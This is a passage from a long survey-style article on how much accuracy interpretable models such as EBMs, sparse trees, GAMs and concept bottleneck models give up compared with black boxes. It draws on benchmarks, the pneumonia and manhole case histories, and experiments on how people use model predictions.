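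An EBM can be hard to read even though every part of it is visible. Koike objects that EBM curves often have irregular shapes that practitioners cannot check against what they know. By default, the standard software allows five pairwise interactions per feature, so a model with 13 features can have 13 curves and 65 surfaces.

Provably optimal sparse decision trees have far fewer parts. The search finds the tree with the lowest sum of training error and leaf penalties without examining every tree. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf and the best tree so far misclassifies 22 percent of cases with six leaves, for a score of 0.28. If the finished leaves of a half-built tree already misclassify 24 percent of all cases, and the tree will need at least five leaves, its score cannot fall below 0.29, so the program can discard it and every tree that would grow from it. The guarantee covers only the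 training data and the yes-or-no questions supplied, so another tree may predict new cases better.

### Measured gaps to black boxes

Rudin and colleagues argue that simple models often match complex ones on structured data, citing evidence from as early as 1993. Large benchmarks support a weaker version of this view.

In a 2022 benchmark, researchers measured what they called the "cost of comprehensibility" on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They limited the interpretable models to seven parts (tree leaves, rules in a list, or coefficients in a linear model), a number taken from research on short-term memory. The black boxes were random forests, support vector machines, neural networks with one hidden layer, and oversized versions of the interpretable models. For each dataset, they compared the best model from each group on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed positives against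 false alarms.

The best black box won on 62 of the 90 datasets. Its lead was small on most of these and very large on a few, while the small models won by a wide margin on a few others, so the average gap is a poor estimate for any one dataset. The gap tended to be larger where a straight boundary could not separate the two classes and smaller where the data were noisier, which fits the theory about noise and simple models. However, the researchers used the same test records to pick each group's winner and to compare the winners, which favours the group with more candidates. They also did not test EBMs, which would have exceeded the seven-part limit.

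*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared GAMs with black-box models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes the results as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Kruschel and colleagues placed EBMs and IGANN, a GAM whose curves come from neural networks, among the GAMs that best balance the two.

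*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared interpretable models with tuned boosted trees on 40 yes-or-no tasks, 24 with real data and 16 with synthetic data. It used nested cross-validation, which tests a model on records that were not used to choose its settings.

Krishnamoorthy's own method, IAIML, limits how many parts a model may have. It divides each feature into bins and scores each pair of features by how much more they reveal about the outcome together than separately. This matters when, for example, two biomarkers are uninformative on their own but predict a disease in combination, because a program that screens features one at a time would discard both. A limited number of the resulting patterns then go into a logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities. RuleFit, an older method, extracts rules from an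 ensemble of trees and keeps a small selection. The results on the 24 real datasets were:

| Model | Mean AUC | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.9094 | 3,051 leaves |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.9079 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 rules and linear terms |
| IAIML, better version | 0.9002 | 140 patterns and features |

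The EBMs lost 0.14 points of AUC to LightGBM, which is negligible next to the spread of about eight points between datasets, so people can have curves they can inspect with almost no loss of accuracy. The compact models, with about 140 parts each, lost about 0.9 points. The EBMs had more parts than XGBoost, but a table cell is easier to interpret than a leaf because all the cells for one feature form a single curve, whereas a boosted ensemble spreads the feature's effect over many trees.

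Krishnamoorthy also argues that FAST may overlook pairs of features that have little effect individually. IAIML beat every other method on tasks built around such pairs. But the EBMs had the highest mean AUC across all the synthetic tasks, 0.935, so this weakness seems to affect only a narrow set of problems.

### Differences among interpretable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers 216 real datasets and sixteen methods, nine for predicting numbers (regression) and seven for yes-or-no classification. It compares interpretable models only with each other, so it shows how much accuracy an analyst can lose by picking the wrong one, but not how large the gap is between interpretable models and black boxes.

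In regression, EBMs ranked first, followed by IGANN, polynomial regression with a penalty on extra terms, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Linear models, single trees and nearest-neighbour prediction came last. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank. As with the CART tree, trying only a linear model on a regression problem could make the accuracy loss from interpretability look larger than it is. This mistake is less likely in classification. It is also less likely in regression when a single feature closely tracks the outcome, because all the methods then performed about equally well.

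*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also tests the models on data that differ from the training data. For regression, the training data left out one quarter of the range of outcomes, and the test data covered only that quarter. For classification, the share of positive cases changed by up to a factor of two between training and test. The regression ranking mostly held, and EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest. Single trees and polynomial regression dropped in the ranking, while linear models with a penalty on large coefficients held up better. Because the comparison includes no black-box models, these tests cannot show whether an interpretability constraint makes a model more or less robust to such changes.

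The more flexible interpretable models took ten to a hundred times as long to train as basic ones. IGANN was the slowest, although the tests ran on a single processor core without the graphics chips that neural networks usually use. Krishnamoorthy's timings show smaller gaps between interpretable models and black boxes. Tuning took 21 seconds on average for an EBM and 126 seconds for RuleFit, compared with about 8 seconds for boosted trees.

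In this benchmark, the sparse trees from exact search predicted slightly less well than ordinary trees. The Monk 2 example, where the optimised tree was more accurate, is therefore not typical of these datasets.

### Keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards

A lender could also avoid losing accuracy by using the black box and explaining it after training. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) measured how much such an explanation conveys by turning it back into a predictor.

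One of the methods Selbæk and Hammer tested, SHAP, credits each feature with a share of each prediction. They sorted the training cases into 20 bins by a feature's value and averaged that feature's credit within each bin to get a curve. They then added the curves of all the features, as in a GAM, fitting only an overall constant. They did the same with partial dependence, which gives the model's average prediction when one feature is set to a chosen value in every record.

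On the eight classification datasets, black boxes from four model families averaged an AUC of 0.917. A GAM with smooth curves (splines) and no pairs, trained directly on the outcomes, reached 0.900. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895, the one from partial dependence 0.890, and a linear model 0.883. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an accurate black box with explanations works well, because it keeps its 1.7-point advantage over the GAM and the explanations convey almost as much about the task as the GAM does. They say this is some evidence against Rudin's advice for high-stakes decisions but does not settle the debate, which also concerns people's ability to audit and contest decisions.

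However, the explanation leaves out the part of the black box that makes it more accurate. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The average output is zero for any value of either feature, so both partial dependence curves are flat and neither feature appears to matter, although together they determine every prediction. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model. They attribute the remaining gap between the explanations and the black box to interactions between features.

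The explanations were also only partly faithful. On all 13 real datasets, SHAP curves accounted for about 80 percent of the variance in the black boxes' outputs, and partial dependence curves for about 70 percent. Selbæk and Hammer estimate that correlation between features, at levels typical of tabular data, reduces the fidelity of these explanations by only 1 to 2 percent. The loss appears larger for partial dependence on their real datasets, since rescaling its curves raised the share of variance they accounted for from 70 to 80 percent. They also left out one dataset on which partial dependence had failed badly for one model.

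The black box therefore gives a lender extra accuracy from interactions between features, which one-feature curves cannot show to an applicant. An EBM with pairwise interaction terms might recover some of the 1.7 points and still show where they come from, but Selbæk and Hammer did not test one.

In the 2022 benchmark, small models trained on a black box's predictions were on average slightly more accurate than small models trained on the original outcomes, possibly because the black box had filtered out some noise. The improvement came on datasets where a black box was the best model to begin with.

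### Have tabular foundation models widened the gap?

Until recently, boosted trees were the standard black box for tabular data. A newer kind, the tabular foundation model, is a neural network pretrained on a very large number of tables, many of them synthetic. It takes the labelled records and the new case together as input and predicts the outcome without further training. Each feature's contribution to the prediction is hard to determine because the information passes through many layers that compare rows and columns.

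In 2025, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues published a model of this type in *Nature*, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. Independent rankings soon followed on TabArena, a public leaderboard with 30 two-class, 8 multi-class and 13 regression datasets, according to *Position* (2026). It uses Elo ratings, which depend on how often each method beats the others. In *TabArena* (2025), the foundation model TabPFNv2 had a rating of 1,414, lower than tuned LightGBM's 1,532. But TabPFNv2 was the best method on 11 datasets and LightGBM on only two, which suggests that TabPFNv2 did very well on some datasets and poorly on others.

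By October 2026, the foundation model Kumo-Tabular had overtaken boosted trees. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks it first of 99 methods, with a score of 1,957. LightGBM, the best of the boosted trees, is 25th with about 1,410. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that a newer version of another foundation model, LimiX-2, moved ahead of Kumo-Tabular in November.

Ratings do not measure the size of accuracy differences, but the leaderboard also lists how much each method's error would fall if users switched to the best method for each dataset. Error would fall by 17.1 percent for LightGBM and 4.4 percent for Kumo-Tabular, so Kumo-Tabular's error is roughly 13 percent lower than LightGBM's. In Krishnamoorthy's comparison, LightGBM had an AUC of 0.909, which is 0.091 short of perfect. Reducing that shortfall by 13 percent would raise AUC by about 1.2 points. Because EBMs roughly match boosted trees, they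 would then trail the best black box by a little over one point, rather than by almost nothing. This estimate is rough because it combines different datasets and error measures.

Some researchers now use foundation models to build interpretable models. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) first fit one linear model to a foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, they use the foundation model to find similar training records and fit a second linear model to the first model's errors on those records. Adding the two models gives a linear rule for that case, and its coefficients show exactly how much each feature adds to the score.

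This method was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2, the foundation model it uses, over 386 classification evaluations. It beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, in 266 of them. TabICLv2 ranks 16th on the October leaderboard, so the gap to the best black box is probably larger. The method is also only partly interpretable. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not explain how features affect which records the foundation model selects or what coefficients result. An applicant could check the arithmetic of the final rule but could not see why the program chose that rule for them.

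*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using the black box only to choose which pairs of features a GAM should include. The finished model is still a GAM, so all of its arithmetic is open to inspection.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of datasets can strongly affect the result. Selbæk and Hammer selected datasets with many continuous features and excluded those made up mainly of yes-or-no columns, because a straight line fits two values as well as a curve does. In Krishnamoorthy's comparison, EBMs came first over all 40 tasks but slightly behind LightGBM on the 24 real ones.

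Tuning can change which model performs better. The developers of IGANN reported that it could beat EBMs, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that EBMs often did better. It attributes the difference to the earlier study's settings, which did not allow EBMs any pairwise interactions. Koike ran XGBoost and EBMs with their default settings, so those results don't show the best that each can do.

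Some measures also exaggerate small differences. A black box that beat an EBM by 0.001 AUC on every dataset would have a much higher Elo rating, although few users would notice the difference. The count of 62 wins in 90 has the same weakness. The best model can differ even between two ordinary performance measures. EBMs had the best mean AUC over Krishnamoorthy's 40 tasks, but LightGBM had the best mean F1 (0.822 against 0.816).

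The deepest disagreement is about which models count as interpretable. The 2022 benchmark treated trees, rule lists and linear models with more than 50 parts as black boxes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counted trees six questions deep, which can have 64 leaves, as interpretable. It also counted nearest-neighbour prediction, because people can look up the stored cases behind each answer. It notes that Kruschel and colleagues' criteria gave decision trees a low interpretability score, which it calls counter-intuitive.

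Interpretability can also be judged by expert ratings. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, asked 20 experts to rank models for simplicity, transparency and explainability, and combined the rankings with the number of parameters. When they used the models to predict star ratings from product reviews, accuracy tended to rise as interpretability fell, but weakly and with many exceptions. An EBM with thousands of table cells would pass some of these tests and fail others. The average loss against boosted trees is close to zero if such an EBM counts as interpretable, and about a point if only models with around a hundred parts count.

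### When the gap grows

Interactions between features are the clearest cause of a large gap. In Koike's tests on predicting bicycle rentals, an EBM without pairwise interaction terms had a typical error of 99.8 rentals. Adding these terms cut the error to 49.4, which closed most of the gap to the better of two black boxes, at 40.6. On California house prices, adding them closed the whole gap, and the EBM's error was 0.462 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.469 for the best black box.

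Pairwise terms cannot capture interactions among three or more features. Suppose the outcome is positive when an odd number of three independent yes-or-no features are true, and each is true half the time. Knowing any two of them does not help predict the outcome, so every curve and surface would be flat. IAIML lost accuracy on synthetic tasks of this kind. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise describes GAMs as weaker on datasets dominated by complex interactions, but competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small.

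The gap also tends to be larger in regression, where the task is to predict a number. *TabAbax* includes results from BeyondArena, a larger benchmark of 142 datasets in which the only interpretable models are linear. In classification, a tuned linear model had an Elo rating of 918, close to 940 for a tuned random forest. In regression, the ratings were 741 and 917. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also found that the choice of model mattered much more in regression. This may be partly because a classifier only has to put cases on the correct side of a boundary or in the right order, while a regression model is penalised for every error in the shape of its curve.

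The accuracy loss also grows as the limit on a model's size becomes stricter. Koike's method replaces the irregular surfaces of an EBM with 15 smooth hills and valleys that people can take in at a glance. On the bicycle data, its error was 66.0 rentals, a third higher than that of the EBM with feature pairs. The EBM without pairs had an error of 99.8, so on this dataset a few simple surfaces for the right pairs predicted rentals more accurately than a detailed curve for every feature.

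## What do interpretability constraints give back?

A lender who gives up a point of accuracy for a readable model may benefit in three ways. The constraint may produce a better model by limiting overfitting, a benefit that theory and experiments support when data are scarce. People may also find and fix faults by reading the model, though the evidence for this consists of persuasive case histories. Finally, loan officers who use the model's predictions may make better decisions, but experiments on users have mostly found no improvement, and sometimes harm.

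### A gain that needs no reader

Restricting training to a smaller class of models can reduce estimation error, even if nobody inspects the trained model. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained several models on 9,847 patient records to predict who would die of pneumonia. On unseen patients, a GAM with pairwise terms had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for a boosted ensemble and 0.846 for a random forest. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, they had data on hundreds of thousands of patients, and the AUCs of the GAM and the boosted ensemble were within 0.0002 of each other. In theory, the GAM's lead should shrink with more data if it came from lower estimation error, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

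Any test on held-out records already includes this gain, so adding it to the measured results as a separate benefit would count it twice. The gain can be large enough to cancel the accuracy loss or make the constrained model more accurate than the unconstrained one.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could identify high-risk pneumonia patients to admit to hospital, so that doctors could treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

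The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which greatly reduced their risk. A hospital that used the prediction to treat them as outpatients would have withdrawn the care that kept their risk low.

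The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They still judged the network too risky for real patients, because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

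Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their GAM on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. The model has 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairwise ones, and its asthma term again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. An analyst can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned false protective effects of chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

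Repairing the asthma term would probably lower the model's accuracy on the usual test. The held-out patients with asthma also went to intensive care, so a model that rates them as high-risk predicts their outcomes less well. The repaired model is better at predicting what would happen to patients whom nobody has yet decided to admit. For asthmatics, this can't be estimated from the records, so doctors have to set the value of the redrawn term from their own knowledge, and the data can't be used to check whether they got it right.

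### Manholes in New York

In 2007, Rudin began working with the power company Con Edison to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. About 1 percent of Manhattan's manholes had a fire or explosion each year, Rudin recalls in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records from the 1880s onwards. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, Rudin writes, but engineers could read the logistic regression models and comment on them. When one model relied on the number of neutral cables, the engineers said the number should not matter, and the team traced the problem to a flaw in the database.

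Rudin concludes that interpretability "had led to more overall accuracy." AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022) reports that, in a test on unseen data, the company could have prevented up to 44 percent of manhole events by acting on the top tenth of the team's ranked list. That figure measures how useful the whole project was and does not isolate the contribution of readable models.

Rudin's accounts differ on how the black boxes compared. AIhub reports that the team found no performance difference between the most basic and the most powerful methods. In the interview with Scallan, Rudin says that after the engineers helped troubleshoot the models and the data, accuracy became much better than the black boxes had ever achieved. Both could be true if the black boxes had used the uncorrected data. In that case, the improvement came largely from correcting the data, which could have helped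 a black box too.

The pneumonia and manhole cases are not controlled comparisons, because neither project gave a second team a black box, the same experts and the same amount of time. Such a team might have found the faults with a post-hoc explanation, since a ranking of important features could also have drawn attention to neutral cables. However, an unfaithful explanation could have hidden the faults. Successful repairs are also more likely to become well known than cases in which an expert removed a surprising pattern that was real. The two cases show that reading a model can expose serious faults that an accuracy score misses, but they don't show how often this happens.

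### Do people use readable models better?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people that tested this. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and only some participants could see its weights. All participants saw the same details of each apartment, and the models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

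In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed the model's predictions more accurately than the other participants did. They did not follow those predictions more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although doing so would have helped them. On ordinary apartments, people with any of the models made smaller errors than people without one, but larger errors than the model alone.

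The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and predicted a price of $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the model's weights had the information to spot the mistake, yet their estimates were on average closer to the bad prediction than those of people who couldn't see them. Those with the visible two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, had the same result.

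This harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It also disappeared in the fourth when a message warned participants that an apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra detail on the screen had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. The participants were members of the public making quick estimates, so we can't infer much from the results about engineers who spend weeks checking a model. But the results are good evidence against assuming that visible weights help people catch mistakes.

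In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person used one black-box and one interpretable model to identify students at risk of failing or houses above a certain price. The black box was a random forest, with or without SHAP explanations, and the interpretable model was a linear model or a decision tree. For each model, participants predicted its output for one case and named its most important feature. On average, their performance on these two exercises did not differ significantly between black-box and interpretable models, and they rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. Participants often assumed that the question at the top of the decision tree used the most important feature, even when it did not.

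The comparison favored black boxes more than it appears to, because every participant received a summary of which features mattered most to the model. Even those without SHAP therefore had a partial explanation. Some participants also misunderstood the question about the most important feature and answered it for the individual case. The experiment suggests that a short summary can be as useful as a full view of a simple model for these two tasks, but it did not test whether people could find a fault.

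Bell and colleagues also found that the best black box and the best interpretable model were within a point of each other in accuracy in both settings, at 89 and 88 percent. But tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, and among the quarter that each model ranked highest, 85 percent were correct for the black box and 78 percent for the best interpretable model. The loss in accuracy can therefore be small overall but larger in the cases people act on. However, this black box was XGBoost, while participants used a random forest, which scored 78 percent.

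People's ratings of explainability do not follow the DARPA chart closely either. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, had about 200 medical students rate how well five kinds of model explained their predictions. Half judged models of heart disease and half judged models for detecting tumours in brain scans. Both groups rated trees and random forests highest and neural networks lowest. Linear regression, which such charts usually place at the most explainable end, was rated no higher than support vector machines.

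On the heart data, the neural network was right 84 percent of the time and the decision tree 74 percent. On the scans, the figures were 89 and 58 percent. Linear regression was right only 44 percent of the time on the scans, while always answering "no tumour" would have been right 55 percent of the time, so poor implementation may account for part of the gap. The ratings measure whether students liked an explanation, not whether they understood it. Students may have rated the forest highly only because they saw a drawing of a tree.

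### The accuracy of people and models together

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) uses 8,723 judgements by clinicians in six settings to compare clinicians who had a model's help with clinicians alone and the model alone. It scores each probability judgement by how close it was to the true outcome. Clinicians with a model's help did better than clinicians alone in every setting, but worse than the model alone. In melanoma diagnosis, a model's help raised clinicians' scores by 0.084 without explanations and by 0.071 with them. The standard errors were about 0.011, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

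*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result for abstract visual puzzles. People solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles alone and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with AI predictions. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities did not detectably change accuracy, but it may have changed which mistakes people made. With written explanations from a language model, people accepted 84 percent of the correct predictions and recovered from only 16 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 76 percent and 38 percent when they saw probabilities.

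*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a more favourable result for people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. It divided each human-AI team's F1 score by the score of the AI alone, and this ratio was about 18 percent higher with what the study calls white-box help than with black-box help. The ratio measures how well people used the AI they had, so it does not by itself show which team was more accurate. The puzzle and melanoma studies varied what people saw beside a prediction, so they are weaker evidence about models that are interpretable by design.

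Professionals may want an interpretable model whether or not it improves their decisions. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, gave cost experts at a German carmaker versions of their usual task, estimating what a new product will cost. The experts mostly preferred linear regression or comparison with past products to a more accurate boosted model. Explainability mattered more to them early in development and when the project was unpredictable, because they then had more reason to question an estimate and discuss it with colleagues. If experts would otherwise ignore the boosted model, a simpler one could lead to better estimates in practice, but Hammann and Wouters measured preferences, not the quality of decisions.

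### When the return is larger than the loss

Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrule a share *s* of its correct predictions. The final error rate is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

Now take 1,000 cases, a black box that is wrong on 100 of them and an interpretable model that is wrong on 120. The numbers are invented:

| Model and review | Model's errors | Errors corrected | Correct predictions overruled | Final errors |
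|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, *c* = 20%, *s* = 1% | 100 | 20 | 9 | 89 |
| Interpretable, *c* = 20%, *s* = 1% | 120 | 24 | 9 | 105 |
| Interpretable, *c* = 40%, *s* = 1% | 120 | 48 | 9 | 81 |
| Interpretable, *c* = 40%, *s* = 3% | 120 | 48 | 26 | 98 |

The interpretable model leads to fewer final errors only if reviewers catch more than about a third of its mistakes, instead of a fifth, without overruling more correct predictions. That is possible, but in the apartment experiments, showing people the model's weights could make them worse at correcting a mistake. Overruling correct predictions can add many errors because most predictions are correct. In the puzzle study, people rejected at least 16 percent of correct predictions. At that rate, reviewers of the black box would add about 140 errors, more than the model made on its own. Those participants were poor at the puzzles, so skilled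 professionals would probably do better.

Repairing an interpretable model before deployment gives it a lasting lead over a black box only if the black box's developers would never have found the fault, or if the repair is a change to the model itself that they could not easily make. Suppose the interpretable model makes 120 errors and the black box makes 100. If engineers read the interpretable model and fix a database fault behind 30 of its errors, it makes 90. But retraining the black box on the corrected data might reduce its errors to 70. The possibility of repair also motivates models that let users correct a named concept by hand, and research that tries to predict a network's failures from its circuits.

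A small loss of accuracy is therefore easiest to justify where experts have time to study the model, the records are messy and a hidden fault could do serious harm. Pneumonia care meets all three conditions, and the modern GAM was no less accurate than the black boxes it was compared with. Choosing between models was harder in the 1990s, because logistic regression trailed the neural network by nine points of AUC on one dataset and nobody knew how many patients the network's hidden faults would have harmed.

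The same two-point loss is harder to justify when a system acts without review, its data are already reliable and its individual mistakes do little harm. People can also sometimes correct a prediction without understanding the model. Rudin told Scallan that a black box is enough for outlining organs in medical images, because a person can fix the outline afterwards.

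## What does it cost to predict through named concepts?

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of properties that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the answer from that list alone. A person can read the list, correct a wrong entry and see the prediction change. On image datasets, the loss in accuracy ranges from nothing to more than ten percentage points, depending mostly on whether the list covers the information needed for the task. Some of the smallest losses come from models in which other information also reaches the final prediction, either by bypassing the list or by being encoded in the concept scores.

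### How the model works

Early models of this kind lost to ordinary neural networks on accuracy, which gave the idea a reputation for being costly. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with a simple way to convert almost any network. A network *g* turns an image *x* into *k* concept scores, and a second model *f* turns the scores into a prediction of the label *y*. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. The concept loss *L<sub>C</sub>* measures how far each score is from its concept label, and the label loss *L<sub>Y</sub>* measures how wrong the final prediction is. Joint training minimises both at once:

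$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the true value of concept *j* in image *i*, and *λ* sets the weight given to the concepts. Sequential training first fits *g* to the concept labels, then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces. Independent training fits *f* to the true concept values instead, so *g*'s mistakes affect *f*'s predictions only once the model is in use. Errors in predicting the label can change what *g* computes for a concept only in joint training.

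Suppose *f* computes totals for two species, a rose-breasted grosbeak and a plain-breasted bird. With invented weights, the grosbeak's total is 4 times the score for "multi-coloured breast" plus the score for "white under the tail". The other bird's total is 4 times the score for "solid breast" plus the same tail score. For a photograph of a grosbeak taken in poor light, *g* gives 0.3 for multi-coloured breast, 0.7 for solid breast and 0.8 for the tail. The totals are 2.0 for the grosbeak and 3.6 for the other bird, so the model predicts the wrong species. A birdwatcher who can see the red patch on the breast changes the multi-coloured score to 1 and the solid score to 0. The totals become 4.8 and 0.8, and the model now predicts grosbeak.

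### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. They also tested it on about 36,000 knee X-rays, using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, to predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Bird species error | X-ray error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
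| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Unconstrained network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Unconstrained, also trained on concept labels | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The last row is the fairest baseline, because that network learned from the same labels but did not have to predict through them. Relative to that baseline, the bottleneck lowered accuracy on birds by 3.7 points with joint training and by about eight points with the other two methods. It did not lower accuracy on X-rays, where the list of concepts leaves out little because radiologists use these concepts when they grade an X-ray. The constraint also seems to have reduced estimation error on X-rays, since a sequential model trained on a quarter of them did about as well as the unconstrained network trained on all of them.

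The bottleneck also reduced error when the data changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The unconstrained network's error rose to 62.7 percent and the joint model's to 48.2 percent. Species with different backgrounds share concepts such as black wings, so the background is a poor predictor of any one concept.

### Correcting concepts by hand

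To simulate an expert's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With every concept corrected, the independent model did best, because its second stage had been trained on true values. In a joint model trained with little weight on the concepts, the scores no longer meant quite what their names suggested, so giving *f* the true values slightly increased the error.

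In most concept bottleneck models, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even though a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, adds hidden classes that each represent a typical combination of concepts. A correction makes the classes that agree with it more probable, by Bayes' rule, and this updates the other concepts. On CUB, five corrections raised accuracy from 72.4 to 96.9 percent, while a model that treats the concepts separately reached 76.8 percent after the same number.

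Real users would probably gain less from corrections on CUB. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same 112 values, set by majority vote among that species' annotations, and Park used the same preprocessing. A correction therefore supplies a fact about the species that may not be visible in the photograph. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species-level labels match what annotators recorded for individual photographs in only about 82 percent of cases. Koh and colleagues corrected only concepts that were visible in the photograph, and still called their results optimistic.

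### Larger image datasets

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so for larger datasets researchers often use a language model to generate the concepts. They then label the images with a vision-language model, which scores how well a phrase matches an image. They usually compare the resulting model with a linear probe, a one-layer classifier that uses the same image features (the numbers a pretrained image network computes) but no concepts.

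Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found large accuracy gaps with ResNet-50, an older image network. On 100 ImageNet categories, their basic concept model was 82.3 percent accurate and the probe 91.3 percent. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, the figures were 33.6 and 47.3 percent. Training the concept model to imitate the probe's outputs raised its accuracy to 85.5 percent on the ImageNet task and 35.4 percent on Places365. With a much stronger image network and a different vision-language model, the gap on the ImageNet task almost disappeared, at 96.1 against 96.6 percent. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, the published concept models they list range from 72.0 to 84.0 percent, but these use different image networks, so the spread is poor evidence of how much accuracy is lost by predicting through concepts.

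*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) compares a linear probe with four concept models on eight datasets. The best concept model equalled or beat the probe on four datasets, including food and flower photographs, and trailed it by 0.5 to 2.4 points on the others. The choice of concept model mattered more than the choice between the probe and the best concept model. On the FunnyBirds dataset, the probe scored 78.8, the best concept model 81.0 and the worst 19.8. Comparing the probe with the best of four models on each dataset somewhat favors the concept models.

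### What a fixed list leaves out

Predicting through a fixed list of concepts loses accuracy mainly because the list leaves out useful information. Park's model put Brewer's blackbirds, American crows and boat-tailed grackles in one hidden class because all three are uniformly black and the 112 concepts barely separate them. If ten equally common species had the same concept values, even a perfect *f* would correctly identify only one in ten of those birds. This is approximation error, so more photographs would not reduce it.

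In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) calls a list of concepts complete if, once they are known, the image adds no information about the label, and argues that incomplete lists are the norm in practice. With only 22 concepts on CUB, an independently trained bottleneck predicted the correct label 47.6 percent of the time.

A long enough list of concepts can stop constraining the model. In many recent models, a matrix *W<sub>c</sub>* turns the image features *h* into concept scores, and another matrix *W<sub>f</sub>* turns the scores into a prediction. The prediction is then *W<sub>f</sub>W<sub>c</sub>h*, so the two matrices act as one. If there are at least as many concepts as image features, *W<sub>f</sub>* can generally undo the effect of *W<sub>c</sub>*, which makes the model a linear probe. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with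 random strings of letters, and the models still exceeded 85 percent accuracy on the 100 ImageNet categories.

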